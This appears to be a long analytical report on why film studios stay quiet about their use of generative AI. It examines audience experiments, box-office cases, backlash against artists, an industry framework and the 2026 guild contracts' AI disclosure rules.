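These experiments show that a label can change opinions even when it is false. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are ‘more wary than willing’ to engage with AI*, researchers at Stanford and Reed College found that people engaged less deeply with music labelled as AI even when a human had composed it.

Studies that change only the label cannot measure how people respond when AI makes the work itself better or worse. Studies that compare AI work with human work have found that people often prefer the AI version when they see no label. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) cites this finding for visual art, along with a poetry study in which AI poems scored higher than human ones but the AI label lowered scores. Those who complained about *Ice Cream Man* were reacting to pictures that looked wrong to them, before anyone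 had confirmed the use of AI. A well-made AI shot might therefore do a film no harm unless it is labelled, but a clumsy one can put viewers off even without a label.

Another weakness of ratings is that people give them after seeing the work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that such answers cannot show whether a label changed what people saw or only what they were willing to say. The difference matters to studios because viewers who enjoy a film as much as ever, but feel they ought to mark it down for using AI, will probably still watch the next one.

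### Do people act on their objections?

Abel and Johnson tested this with money in an experiment on 654 Americans, whom they recruited in December 2024. They introduced the participants to the work of the writer Jason Brown, then had them all read the first part of the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in Brown's style. They told half the participants that ChatGPT had written it and let the rest assume that Brown had.

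The researchers interrupted the story halfway through and asked participants what they would give up to read the ending. Participants could offer part of a 50-cent bonus and up to six minutes of dull typing. The researchers then drew an amount at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much gave up the drawn amount and read on. Under this rule, people do best by offering what the ending is really worth to them, because a higher offer could make them give up too much and a lower one could make them miss an ending they wanted.

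The group that knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower. A typical rating from that group would have ranked about 39th from the bottom among 100 ratings from people who believed Brown had written it. But the two groups spent nearly the same time reading, and their average offers differed by only a fifth of a cent in money and about two seconds in work.

Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for a human's writing, about the same as the share who told NRG that AI would make them less interested in a film. These participants rated the story much lower when it was labelled as AI, but the label hardly affected how much they offered for its ending.

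This is the best evidence that people's objections to AI exaggerate its effect on what they buy, but the participants were already in the middle of a story and wanted to know what happened. A cinema has to persuade people before the film starts, when an objection to AI could easily lead them to choose something else. Abel and Johnson also note that people made their offers in private, whereas in ordinary life some might pay extra for human work to show others what they value. That could apply to films, since people often choose them with friends and discuss them afterwards.

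### What box-office figures can show

Few films have made AI so prominent that most ticket-buyers must have known about it. One was *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, the first AI-generated feature to reach Chinese cinemas, which opened in October 2026. Ganglani (2026) reported in *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* that it had taken about $180,000 by 26 October, against a budget of $1.5 million. Stanley Rosen, who studies Chinese film at the University of Southern California, took this as a sign that the public distrusts AI in feature films but accepts it in short ones.

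Chinese companies released more than 120,000 microdramas, short serials for phones, in the first quarter of 2026, and over 95% were AI-generated. But these figures don't measure viewership. A microdrama can cost as little as $3,000, so a producer can afford many failures.

*Sanxingdui* shows that an openly AI-made film can fail, as any film can. To blame AI for the result, one would need to know how a conventional film with the same story, marketing and number of screens would have done. The takings combine several possible effects: some people may have stayed away because of the AI, others because the film looked bad, and a few may have gone out of curiosity.

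The release of *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film by Zack London, will test whether American audiences avoid AI. Generative AI created every image in the film, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026). It opened in Los Angeles on 4 December for a qualifying run (Brooks, *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, 2026), and big cinema chains are due to show it from late January. Even a clear success or failure would be weak evidence of how audiences respond to ordinary studio films, in which AI usually generates a few minutes of images around human actors.

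Some films made with AI, such as *Late Night with the Devil* and *Ice Cream Man*, have had mixed results at the box office, but their reviews may explain this. No one knows how many ticket-buyers had heard about the AI. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, 14% of people could not correctly recall who had written the story they had just read, even though the name appeared directly above it. A far larger share of cinema-goers will have missed a dispute in the trade press.

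Streaming figures are no easier to interpret. Netflix has not named most of its roughly 300 titles made with generative AI, so subscribers could not have avoided them on purpose. The company could learn much more by showing a notice about AI on one series' page to a random half of subscribers and comparing how many in each half pressed play. Both halves would be choosing whether to watch the same series, so reviews and marketing could not explain any difference.

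### The arithmetic of staying silent

A studio that cares only about money has to compare two costs. If it announces its use of AI, it may lose some viewers at once. If it says nothing, it loses nothing unless someone finds out, but it may then lose more. Silence is the cheaper choice when

*chance of discovery × cost of discovery < cost of announcing.*

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models a version of this comparison for people who post on online platforms. Viewers value openly labelled AI work at a fraction *f* of what it would otherwise be worth to them. If the platform catches a creator hiding AI, viewers also trust the creator less, which multiplies that value by a second fraction, *k*. A film that would earn *R* if nobody thought about AI would therefore lose *R*(1 − *f*) if the studio announced its use of AI and *R*(1 − *fk*) if hidden use were discovered.

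In the model, *f* varies evenly between 0 and 1 across viewers, so the average viewer would value labelled work at half its normal worth. This assumption keeps the mathematics simple, but the drop is far larger than the 6.2% fall in the experiments on writing. The numbers below are based on a milder reaction and are illustrative, not estimates for any real film.

Suppose a film would earn the studio $100 million and *f* is 0.96, so announcing the AI costs $4 million. The studio would lose roughly that much if one in ten of the people who told NRG they would be less interested stayed at home, and nobody came because of the AI. Suppose also that *k* is about 0.83, so discovery costs $20 million.

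If the chance of discovery is 5%, silence costs the studio $1 million on average, which is $3 million less than announcing its use of AI. If the chance is 50%, silence costs $10 million on average, so announcing is cheaper. The two choices cost the same at 20%.

On these assumptions, a studio would keep quiet about AI storyboards, which almost nobody outside the production sees, and disclose an AI-generated cartoon that the whole audience will watch. Studios behave roughly this way, but they could be keeping quiet about storyboards out of habit, without ever having made this calculation.

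The cost of discovery is the hardest to estimate from the evidence. Surveys and labelling experiments suggest a range for the cost of announcing, and the chance of discovery clearly depends on whether viewers can see the AI. But the experiments described here told people about the AI rather than letting them catch someone hiding it, so they provide no value for *k*. The films exposed in 2026 don't provide one either. If the cost of announcing stays at $4 million, the answer depends heavily on *k*.

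| Illustrative cost of discovery | Silence is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 80% |
| $20 million | 20% |
| $80 million | 5% |

The financial loss also depends on when the AI use becomes public. A studio could lose much of its audience if the news breaks before opening weekend, but six months later it has already sold most of its tickets. A streaming service might lose a few subscribers, with no way to trace the cancellations to one film.

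More than a quarter of NRG's respondents said AI would make them more interested in a film, so a studio could even profit from disclosing that it used AI if enough of them bought tickets. NRG advises that studios which communicate clearly about AI "will have an advantage", but its survey did not compare studios that disclose their use of AI with studios that don't.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* cites research showing that when only some items carry a warning, people find the unmarked ones more credible. If film audiences react the same way, a studio that announces its use of AI makes its silent competitors' films seem more human-made, so each studio has a reason to wait for the others to disclose first.

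The sum also leaves out motives other than money. Ben Affleck said he had used AI "for lots of things" in *Animals*, a thriller that Netflix released in October 2026. According to Ganglani, Affleck hesitated to say which things because films are meant to "foster the illusion of reality". Film-makers kept quiet about their tricks for that reason long before AI, and the reason would apply even if no viewer objected to the technology.

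The calculation also leaves out honesty towards viewers. In the example, the $4 million that the studio protects by keeping quiet comes from people who would have stayed at home if they had known about the AI. The studio counts their tickets as a gain, but those viewers have paid for something they would have refused, and in that sense they are worse off even if nobody ever discovers the AI.

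## Does opposition from actors, directors and artists keep studios quiet?

Opposition within the industry probably keeps some people quiet about AI, but it seems to affect individual artists more than the companies that employ them.

A star or director who dislikes AI can stop a studio from making a film, because audiences and investors want that particular person, whereas a cinema-goer who dislikes it deprives the studio of only one ticket sale. Stars and directors depend on colleagues to recommend them for jobs, join their crews and vote for them for awards. Even a director who doesn't object to AI may therefore avoid a film known for using it.

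A small minority of objectors can cause trouble for a film because so many people have to agree to make it. In August 2025 Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA estimated that as many as 15% of the union's 160,000 members would prefer AI not to exist, TheWrap reported. If 15% of performers objected, a producer who picked ten at random would have about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of picking at least one objector. Most objectors would presumably still take the job, so the chance of a refusal is much lower. But a producer can't easily replace a star whose involvement secured the film's funding.

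Actors who turn down a part over AI have little reason to announce it, so public criticism is easier to document than refusals. In April 2025, the actor Natasha Lyonne announced that *Uncanny Valley*, her first feature as director, would use AI from her own company, Asteria. One Reddit user complained that she had gone on strike to protect herself from AI and was now using it against other creative people. Lyonne answered that the company's model had learned from licensed material, but this did little to calm her critics. She told Variety she had become "some weird Darth Vader character". The unnamed executive who told TheWrap that celebrities were hiding their AI projects is a weak source, but Lyonne's experience shows why celebrities might do so.

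Less famous workers have similar worries. *The Limits of Disruption* summarises a pilot study in which visual-effects artists were cautiously optimistic about generative AI but had strong concerns about reputational risk, copyright infringement and insecure incomes.

### *Punky Duck*

On 27 May 2026 Amazon announced that Prime Video had ordered three animated series from its GenAI Creators' Fund, which its film studio and cloud-computing business run together. One was *Punky Duck*, created by Jorge Gutiérrez, the director of *The Book of Life*. Tangermann reports in *Amazon’s AI-Generated Animated Series Canceled After Relentless Derision* that Amazon called the order a "creative breakthrough".

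Gutiérrez had a practical reason to accept, since he had spent years developing ideas at the older studios and *Punky Duck* went from first pitch to approval in two months. He described it as an experiment with "artists driving tech, and not the other way around", according to Bleeding Cool's *Jorge R. Gutierrez Cutting Ties with Amazon/AI Animation Program*.

Many animators instead saw it as an endorsement of tools that threaten their jobs and exploit their work, Lang wrote. Their worry about jobs had some basis. Senior people at Amazon hoped AI would make animated series quicker to produce, with a handful of people animating a scene that now takes dozens, according to Gizmodo. Critics could also accuse Gutiérrez of hypocrisy, because he had criticised generative AI in posts between 2023 and 2025, according to TheWrap's *Jorge Gutierrez Drops Out of Amazon’s GenAI Series After Backlash*.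 Someone edited his Wikipedia page to call him a "sellout".

Some of the pressure on Gutiérrez came from people he knew. The day after the announcement, Guillermo del Toro, who had produced Gutiérrez's *The Book of Life*, promoted a Mexican stop-motion film and other animation as "made by humans for humans". He didn't name Gutiérrez, but Kotaku (2026) treated the posts as a rebuke. The voice actor Billy West addressed Gutiérrez directly, writing that using AI made an artist "a soul stealer, a grave robber of sorts".

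On Thursday Gutiérrez said he would leave his comments open so that people could vent, but would report anyone who threatened him, his wife or his son. On Friday he wrote, "I have decided to drop out of the AI program at Amazon." He said he had wanted to show artists driving the technology, apologised to those he had upset and promised to do better.

The statement doesn't mention the threats. In a separate post Gutiérrez said that "the racist stuff and the attack on my kid were too much". He later told Variety that he and his wife had received death threats and that someone had posted their home address online, according to GeekTyrant's *Animator Jorge Gutiérrez Quickly Killed His Own Amazon Show After Death Threats*. "I was taking my family to hell by doing this," he said.

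The threats are therefore the best-supported reason for his withdrawal, though colleagues' disapproval may have contributed. He probably meant the apology for animators and fans, since people do not normally apologise to those who threaten their children. He was also developing a Speedy Gonzales film at Warner Bros., for which he would presumably need animators willing to work with him.

Amazon had not commented publicly on Gutiérrez's departure when Lang wrote about it, and it did not immediately respond to TheWrap. The only account of the studio's reaction comes from Gutiérrez, who said it told him, "You do whatever is best for your family."

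Amazon had lost one series but continued to publicise AI. In September it used its press site to promote *Flicker*, a short film that a team at its studio had made with AI tools. But Gutiérrez had feared for his family, and other artists could reasonably conclude from his experience that they should keep their names off such announcements.

*Punky Duck* also differs from most of the studios' undisclosed AI use. The fund existed to encourage film-makers to adopt AI, so Amazon could hardly have hidden the use of it. The objectors were reacting to the announcement and had no finished episode to judge.

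Being open about AI could not have settled another dispute over the fund. *Cupcake & Friends*, one of the other two series, used a character that the cartoonist Loryn Brantz had created while working at BuzzFeed. Brantz said BuzzFeed had assured her it would do nothing with the character without her input, but had now turned it into a "soulless AI puppet". She called for a boycott of BuzzFeed and all AI-generated animation.

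The A.V. Club's *Director Jorge Gutiérrez becomes inaugural dropout from Amazon's inaugural AI series* joked that AI was starting to call for the kind of public apology once expected for sexual misconduct or racism. The comparison is exaggerated, but it is difficult to use AI and keep colleagues' respect. Gutiérrez said he had found AI to be "a black-and-white issue", with no middle ground between being for it and against it.

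### Who objects, and to what?

Other film-makers' public positions are more varied than he suggested.

| Person | Stated view of AI |
|---|---|
| Kane Parsons, director of *Backrooms* | Would make it disappear if he could |
| Christopher Nolan, director of *The Odyssey* | It is a "Trojan Horse", and people should be sceptical of its champions' motives |
| Guillermo del Toro, director of *Pan's Labyrinth* | Artists lose something when they replace the process of making with prompts |
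| Travis Knight, head of the stop-motion studio Laika | It is "the furthest thing from human", and he is nervous about it |
| Pete Docter, chief creative officer of Pixar | It can be useful if artists make the creative decisions |
| Jared Bush, chief creative officer of Walt Disney Animation Studios | The form does not matter as long as the work expresses its creator |
| Jeffrey Katzenberg, former head of DreamWorks Animation | Artists should negotiate consent, credit and pay |
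| Cary Woods, producer of *Kids* | It is another tool, and could bring more stories to the screen |
| Jon Erwin, director of *Young Washington* | It is "creatively addictive" |
| George Lucas, creator of *Star Wars* | It is the future, and opposing it is like preferring horses to cars |

A studio could satisfy some of these people, but not all, by changing how it uses AI. In *Guillermo Del Toro On What Artists Lose When Using AI* (Lang, 2026), del Toro's objection is about practical effects and the lucky accidents that happen while artists make things by hand. Asking artists' permission and paying them would not bring those accidents back. A studio that hopes to release Nolan's or del Toro's next film therefore has a reason to say little about AI, even if it uses AI fairly.

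Talent agents are more willing to negotiate. Alexandra Shannon works for Creative Artists Agency (CAA), which represents many leading actors. She told The Economist that some of her clients had worried during the 2023 strikes about model-makers exploiting their faces and voices, but were now excited about AI, provided it came with "consent, controls and compensation". Agencies take a share of their clients' earnings, so CAA would profit from paid uses of AI. A studio can meet the clients' three conditions in a private contract without telling the audience.

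Katzenberg's list, as described in *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation* (Lang, 2026), includes credit instead of controls. Giving credit would usually mean putting a name on the screen, which need not reveal that AI was involved. Consent and pay do little for an illustrator whom no one hires, and Lang points out that Katzenberg mostly left open what would happen to artists who lose their jobs.

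In June 2026, Martin Scorsese backed the use of AI for planning shots. The Art Directors Guild, whose members include storyboard artists and illustrators, objected, according to *AI Got Martin Scorsese and the Art Directors Guild Isn't Happy* (Tolleson, 2026). Storyboard artists make their living drawing images for planning shots, so they have reason to oppose this use of AI even though viewers have little reason to mind it.

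A studio that worried only about audiences would hide the AI that people can see in the film but talk freely about AI-generated storyboards, while one that worried about artists' reactions would keep quiet about the storyboards too. In practice, studios give titles and shot counts for finished effects but speak only generally about planning. This fits worry about artists better, though habit could also explain it. Studios can't hide generated storyboards from the crew working from them, so public silence could only prevent criticism from artists outside the production.

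### The private talks

Powerful people in Hollywood have been cautious about even discussing AI, as Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin's meetings on the subject show. The first took place in November 2023, just after the strikes, in the Los Angeles studio of the artist Refik Anadol, whose work with AI had impressed Kennedy. The group later met at the American Film Institute. Mira Lane, a Google vice-president who joined the group, told Rushfield that the institute was a good neutral venue because its board includes the heads of the big studios and all the guilds.

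Rushfield, who sometimes moderated the discussions, was not allowed to give a full list of participants, but could say that they included Oscar-winning film-makers, well-known actors, studio executives and prominent people from Silicon Valley. He writes that many of them had been suspicious of one another. The Ankler (2026) described the discussions as "often heated". Privacy presumably let a director try out an opinion, or a studio executive admit a doubt, without having to defend it in public.

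Most of the names remained secret after the group published its framework in August 2026, when 120 people attended a larger event. Participants may have feared the same treatment as Lyonne and Gutiérrez, or they may have been bargaining as usual, since studios and unions often explore compromises in private before committing themselves. Several participants who spoke by name work with the technology and had less to lose. They included Lane and Jessica Sittig, a former Google and Apple technologist who introduced Kennedy to people in Silicon Valley.

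### What the framework asks for

The framework, *Human Generative Workflows*, proposes asking where AI was used in a film, by whom and with how much control, rather than whether it was used. Besides the embedded tools that most productions already use, it describes two kinds of generative work. In a "human generative workflow", artists build generative models into their usual software, supply their own pictures, and repeatedly correct the results. In "machine generative" work, a machine produces faces, voices, performances or stories from prompts in place of human creative work.

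The group cites *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, the short that Connie He made with custom models, as an example of the human kind. When the models' frames looked wrong, the artists painted over them and retrained the models. About forty-five people worked on the six-minute film, so AI did not obviously save labour.

The framework stresses that such custom models learn from a team's own art rather than the open internet, but this is true only of the last stage of training. One method it names, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a large ready-made model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. For example, if the large model contains a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA can add the product of two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. The artists' paintings then determine about 131,000 numbers, while the 16.8 million in the original table still come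 from whatever the developer used to train the model. Artists who object to how companies gathered that material would have the same objection to a carefully supervised workflow.

The group knowingly left training data, licensing, consent and what happens to displaced workers for separate discussion. The document says that human generative workflows are not a tool for replacing writers and actors, but it doesn't say the same for concept artists and effects artists. Google also has a commercial interest in the framework's success, since its engineers helped make the film used as the model of good practice.

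The framework does not call for studios to disclose their use of AI. It suggests that productions could use its categories internally, in credits and in documents for the guilds, and that the categories could "eventually" serve audiences. It also recommends working with the labelling schemes that film-makers and certification companies have begun. For the next negotiation, it proposes starting with actors' consent to machine-made performances, where the group thinks agreement is closest.

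Kennedy herself seems to have gone further. According to Particle.news' *Kathleen Kennedy Questions AI’s Place in Filmmaking at Runway Summit*, a brief summary of a talk in New York, she called for clear disclosure of how developers train models and when productions use AI tools, to reduce distrust among creative people. She apparently meant this disclosure more for her colleagues than for ticket-buyers.

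The blog Magpie thought the framework sensible but doubted that film-makers, or even studios, would decide the matter. It argued that technology companies were pressing for a free-for-all and that governments might already be unable to control what happened to intellectual property. An agreed vocabulary doesn't oblige companies to use it. A studio that wanted to avoid criticism could also describe prompted footage as a human workflow, because outsiders can't see how many times an artist corrected it.

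Semafor made a similar distinction in a newsletter. It compared AI backgrounds around real actors to a faster kind of conventional computer graphics, but argued that the industry should encourage film-makers to tell audiences, critics and awards judges about AI-generated actors, extras, artwork and costumes. Some film-makers would go further. Almost two-thirds of film-makers believe that AI use should be clearly communicated to audiences, according to AI Magazine (2026), which credits the figure to the International Documentary Association. Documentary-makers may feel more strongly about this than other directors, because viewers can mistake a generated image for evidence.

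If these views are common, many people who object to AI also want studios to be open about using it. But the hostile reaction to each announcement gives studios and artists a reason to stay silent.

### All AI, or the uses that replace people?

Film-makers seem unafraid of their colleagues' reaction to some kinds of AI. The team that created the blue eyes in *Dune: Part Two* spoke openly about using machine learning, and visual effects professionals nominated the work for an award.

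The reaction to generative AI is much harsher, even when the people using it promise not to replace anyone. Lyonne emphasised licensed training material and Gutiérrez wanted artists in control, but critics of both still feared for other people's jobs. When the actor Breckin Meyer told his daughter, a drama student, about *Echo Hunter*, an AI short he starred in, she also assumed that AI had replaced people and asked, "Wait, are you not in it?" He explained that he had worked with a director and a full production team. If film-makers announce only that they used "AI", people may imagine the worst use of it, so opposition to replacing people can also discourage film-makers from mentioning uses that replace no one.

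But opposition from an important artist does not always silence a studio. A24 publicised its partnership with Google even though Parsons, who had directed its recent hit, wanted AI gone altogether. Netflix and Amazon have also continued to promote their AI work. All three companies had investors, partners or customers to impress, and a company can ignore disapproval from a director more easily than a director can ignore it from a future crew.

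This difference may help explain why Netflix announced about 300 titles made with generative AI but named only a few. Criticism of the total falls on the company, but when a title is named, its director, designers and cast might have to answer for a decision that someone else made. Netflix has not given this as its reason, and its shareholders may have had no use for a list of titles.

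## What must studios tell the guilds, and does the public learn of it?

People with the most reason to object to AI on a film often have a contractual right to hear about it before the public does. In 2026 the writers', performers' and directors' guilds each agreed a new four-year contract with the AMPTP, and each contract obliges producers to tell someone about certain uses of AI. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Jackson Lewis, describes the performers' contract as centred on faces and voices, and the writers' contract as centred on scripts and what companies do with them. Who a producer must tell therefore depends mainly on whose work the AI affects.

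### Writers

Before their 2023 contract, screenwriters worried that studios would use software to write a first draft and then hire a person to revise it, which pays much less. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) quotes Mike Schur, creator of *The Good Place* and a member of the WGA's bargaining committee, who feared that the companies might "just go…‘we don’t need you’" before the next talks in 2026.

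According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide the union updated in November 2026, a company must disclose when any material it gives a writer is AI-generated or contains AI-generated material. Writers need this information to claim the pay and credit the contract gives them. Software cannot count as a writer under the contract, and a person hired to improve an AI-generated screenplay receives the pay of a first writer. The AI draft cannot reduce that person's credit. These terms remove most of what a producer would save by starting with an AI draft.

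The duty to disclose applies only to material the writer receives. An executive who asks a chatbot for a better ending and pastes the answer into a page of notes must disclose that. It is less clear whether the executive must disclose anything if they read the answer and then suggest the ending aloud in a meeting. A studio that uses AI to summarise scripts it then rejects gives no material to anyone, so the duty does not apply.

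Writers also have obligations to the company: they may use AI only with its consent and must follow its policies, although it can't force them to use AI. A screenwriter who consults a chatbot without asking therefore has a reason to hide it from the studio. This could explain some of the secrecy that Janice Min described among writers, and it would mean that neither the studio nor the audience knows AI was used.

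### The meetings, and what the guild may repeat

Under the writers' contract, each company must also meet the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss and review information about how the company uses and intends to use generative AI in developing and producing films. The memorandum that the WGA (2026) agreed with the AMPTP on 4 April makes these meetings "subject to appropriate confidentiality agreements".

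The contract lasts until May 2030, so the guild could hold eight or more such meetings with each company. It might learn a great deal and be unable to tell its members or the public. But the clause does not oblige a company to go through its films one by one, so a studio could give a general presentation about its tools and argue that it had met its obligation. Outsiders could not judge whether the guild had learned anything useful.

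The same clause also preserves the guild's rights under American labour law, including the right to seek information it needs to enforce the AI rules. This right would help most when the guild already suspected a breach, for instance because a member had reported an AI-generated draft. The guild asks members to contact it if anyone gives them AI-generated material or asks them to use AI.

In April, TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reported the guild's view that it had expanded its access to information about how studios were using AI. The WGA's own summary of the deal lists only one new duty, which is that a company must give written notice if it licenses writers' work to train an AI system. The guild can then ask for a meeting about the terms, including any payment to writers. These talks are subject to confidentiality agreements.

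The licensing notice applies only when the company has granted a paid licence to an unaffiliated business. That business must be training a commercial system that is open to the public and creates new material. The clause doesn't apply if a studio trains a private tool on its own scripts, and it seems not to apply if the tool belongs to a company the studio owns. Because the duty arises when the company "grants" a licence, the guild may hear about a deal only after both sides have signed it.

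SAG-AFTRA negotiated almost the same clause for recorded performances, with the same confidentiality provision. The Miami Herald reported that studios must also notify the DGA if they license a director's work for AI training. So a company could notify all three unions of a deal without any of them telling the film's actors, writers or director.

### Performers

SAG-AFTRA's contract took effect on 1 July 2026, after 91.4% of those voting approved it, according to Screen Daily. Its rules about digital replicas mostly require consent, so producers have to give performers some information. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) outlines the changes.

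Software can now build a replica of an actor from the footage shot for a film, so the producer no longer needs to scan the actor. The new contract clarifies that these replicas have the same protections as those made from scans. Without that clarification, a producer might have claimed that it didn't need consent from actors who were never scanned.

Producers who want to scan a performer must have an "articulable business reason" for seeking consent, but they do not have to volunteer that reason when they hire someone. An extra in the position of Alexandra Rubalcaba, who was scanned for *WandaVision*, could therefore still agree to a scan without hearing why the studio wanted it. The union can ask about the reason later, but the rule is useful only if the extra or the union knows to ask.

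Smaller changes to an actor's performance need no further consent, so long as they stay within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The new contract limits "scripted" to a script that the actor received by the last day of performing the scene. Without that limit, a producer could write new lines months later, have a replica speak them, and call the result scripted. On *Cliff Booth*, David Fincher joined the picture from one take to the sound from another, which would probably fall within the exception because his actors had performed both.

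Producers have been free to dub films and series into foreign languages using a replica of an actor's voice without asking the actor. The new contract requires consent, but only for productions that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027. A film that starts shooting before then could still be released in 2028 with its star's voice replicated in Korean without consent. A leading actor's personal contract may well be stricter, but most performers have less bargaining power.

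The contract also requires producers to let only people with a legitimate business need access replicas, and to take reasonable steps to prevent copying. These precautions are sensible for a file that can imitate someone's face, but they also mean that fewer crew members can say how a production used it.

### Synthetics

A producer must notify the union when it wants to use a Synthetic, the contract's term for an AI-generated character that passes for a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real one. The term applies only if the producer has hired nobody for the role and no real person supplies the voice. A generated face with a hired actor's voice would therefore seem to fall outside the definition.

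The union had been expected to demand that producers pay what a human would have earned for the part whenever they used a Synthetic. People called this the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that two studio sources said the idea was a non-starter because the studios regarded their use of synthetic performers as hypothetical.

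The two sides agreed that the producer must notify the union and bargain with it. The producers also agreed that they do not intend to put a Synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. For example, if a producer wants a generated character to fall from a burning roof because the stunt is too dangerous, the union can reply that a replica of a paid performer could fall just as well. The producer then has to explain what the Synthetic would add.

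The contract does not define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap. If talks fail, the union can take the case to an arbitrator and seek more than the performer's lost pay. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, its chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month, which could be awkward for a production that has already booked a stage. He also considers the vagueness useful because companies can't be sure what an arbitrator will decide, and "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent".

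The agents' summary mentions confidentiality agreements for the licensing talks but not for notices about Synthetics. Unless the full contract or a separate agreement prevents it, the union could presumably tell the public about a studio's plan to cast one. Casting a Synthetic would be the hardest use of AI for a studio to keep quiet while obeying the contract, though the studios say they have not yet done it.

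### Directors

Directors may be the first to learn of a studio's plans to use AI. According to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*, a studio negotiating a director's employment must disclose whether and how it will use AI on the project. Candidates who dislike AI can then turn the job down, but ticket-buyers may never learn what the studio disclosed.

That disclosure can cover only what the studio has planned by then. For later decisions, directors rely on a 2023 rule that bars an employer from using generative AI in a film's creative elements without consulting the director. According to the DGA's summary of directors' rights on feature films, producers must inform directors of creative proposals as soon as possible and consider their advice in good faith. A producer who has done both can still go ahead over the director's objections.

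The DGA (2026) described the 2026 deal in stronger terms, saying that it "establishes Director's control over AI-generated footage". *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (DGA, 2026), the guild's advice to television directors, puts the principle as "footage is footage", meaning that directors have the same rights over a shot whether it comes from a camera or a computer. This protects them from a studio that might generate extra scenes without their knowledge, but it doesn't give them the final cut, which many directors lack on filmed footage too.

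The rule also depends on what counts as generative AI. The DGA's summary defines it as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content based on them. Taken literally, that definition could include CopyCat, the software used for the blue eyes in *Dune: Part Two*, whereas the WGA's guide treats the AI in visual effects as "traditional". A producer could try to exploit this difference to avoid a consultation, but on most films it would be unusual to change the leading characters' eyes without involving the director anyway.

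The 2023 directors' deal also provided for twice-yearly meetings about AI, and the new deal renews that provision. The AMPTP memorandum (2026) carries forward existing sideletters (supplementary agreements) unless the parties agreed otherwise.

### The crew

IATSE and its Animation Guild did not take part in the 2026 negotiations. They bargained in 2024, and their contracts run until the middle of 2027. IATSE announced at the time that employers could not require anyone to write AI prompts in a way that displaced another worker covered by the contract. This rule limits what a supervisor can ask of a crew member, but it does not require studios to report what software a film used.

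These unions represent many of the people most affected by the less visible uses of AI. Storyboard artists and illustrators, for instance, belong to IATSE through the Art Directors Guild. A promise to consult the director does little for them if the director wants AI-generated storyboards.

### One film, four uses of AI

Suppose a studio starts shooting a drama in early 2027 under all three of the 2026 contracts. It uses generative AI for the storyboards, a street behind two actors, the lead actor's voice in the Spanish version, and a man in a crowd.

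| Use of AI | Who must hear about it under the three contracts | Who need not |
|---|---|---|
| Storyboards | The director, and a writer if the company gives them the images | The cast and SAG-AFTRA |
| Street behind two actors | The director | The two actors, the writer and SAG-AFTRA |
| Lead actor's voice in Spanish | Perhaps the director; the actor only if shooting starts on or after 1 July 2027 | The actor, on this film |
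| Man in the crowd, copied from a real extra | The extra, who must consent, and the director | The writer |
| Man in the crowd, wholly generated | SAG-AFTRA, if he counts as a Synthetic, and the director | The writer |

The storyboards help determine how the film will look, so they should count as a creative element on which the studio must consult the director. If the studio had already decided to use AI for them, it should have said so before the director signed. A writer has a right to know that AI was used only if the writer receives the storyboards with a request to rewrite a scene.

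In the case of the street, a producer can fail to give notice without meaning to. The contracts bind the producer, who can't report the use of an image generator if the vendor's artist never mentioned it. The director may approve the finished shot without knowing there was any AI use to discuss. The two actors have no right to be told, because the software was not used on their faces, bodies or voices.

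The Spanish voice imitates the lead actor, but this film starts shooting too early for the new consent rule to apply. Even on a later film, the rule would not seem to cover an anonymous machine voice, because it would not replicate the actor. An anonymous voice would not easily fit the definition of a Synthetic either, since the studio has hired a human for the role. The DGA's summary of feature directors' rights covers the re-recording of lines but does not mention foreign-language voices, so the director would have to rely on the general rule about creative elements to claim a right to notice.

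Figures in a crowd are the hardest to classify. A copy of a real extra is a digital replica, and the extra must consent. A generated figure who walks up to the camera looks like a Synthetic, and the studio should tell the union before using it. But if the figure is thirty pixels high at the back of a stadium, a producer could argue that it gives no "clear impression" of being a human performer, or that it isn't playing a role. The question matters because film-makers have acknowledged using AI for crowds more readily than for almost anything else involving people.

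Studios could use AI in some common ways without having to notify anyone outside the team doing the work. One is noise reduction, provided nobody classes the software as generative. Another is AI art that a producer makes for a pitch before hiring a writer or director, although the director may have a right to hear about it later if it guides the design. In all these cases, the studio could comply with all three contracts and release the film without telling the audience about the AI.

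### Does fear of the unions explain the silence?

In 2025, people in the film business suggested that studios kept quiet about AI because they feared the unions. Studios might fear that publicity would alert a union to a breach of its contract or give the union more leverage in the next negotiation.

The first explanation makes sense when a producer has broken the rules or thinks an arbitrator might say so. A studio that put an AI-generated waiter in a café scene without notifying SAG-AFTRA, for example, would be unwise to discuss him in an interview. But the union's complaint would be about the missing notice, so a studio that feared an expensive arbitration could protect itself better by telling the union than by hoping nobody recognised the waiter as AI-generated.

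Publicizing the use of AI can expose a company to a union complaint, as a video game dispute shows. In May 2025 *Fortnite* let players talk to Darth Vader in an AI-generated version of James Earl Jones's voice, with his family's approval. Within days SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the federal National Labor Relations Board, accusing a subsidiary of the game's maker of replacing performers' work without giving the union notice or a chance to bargain. The union could easily learn of the voice because it was a heavily promoted feature. The case concerned a different industry and contract, but a film producer could conclude from it either that it is safer to say less in public or that it is better to contact the union first.

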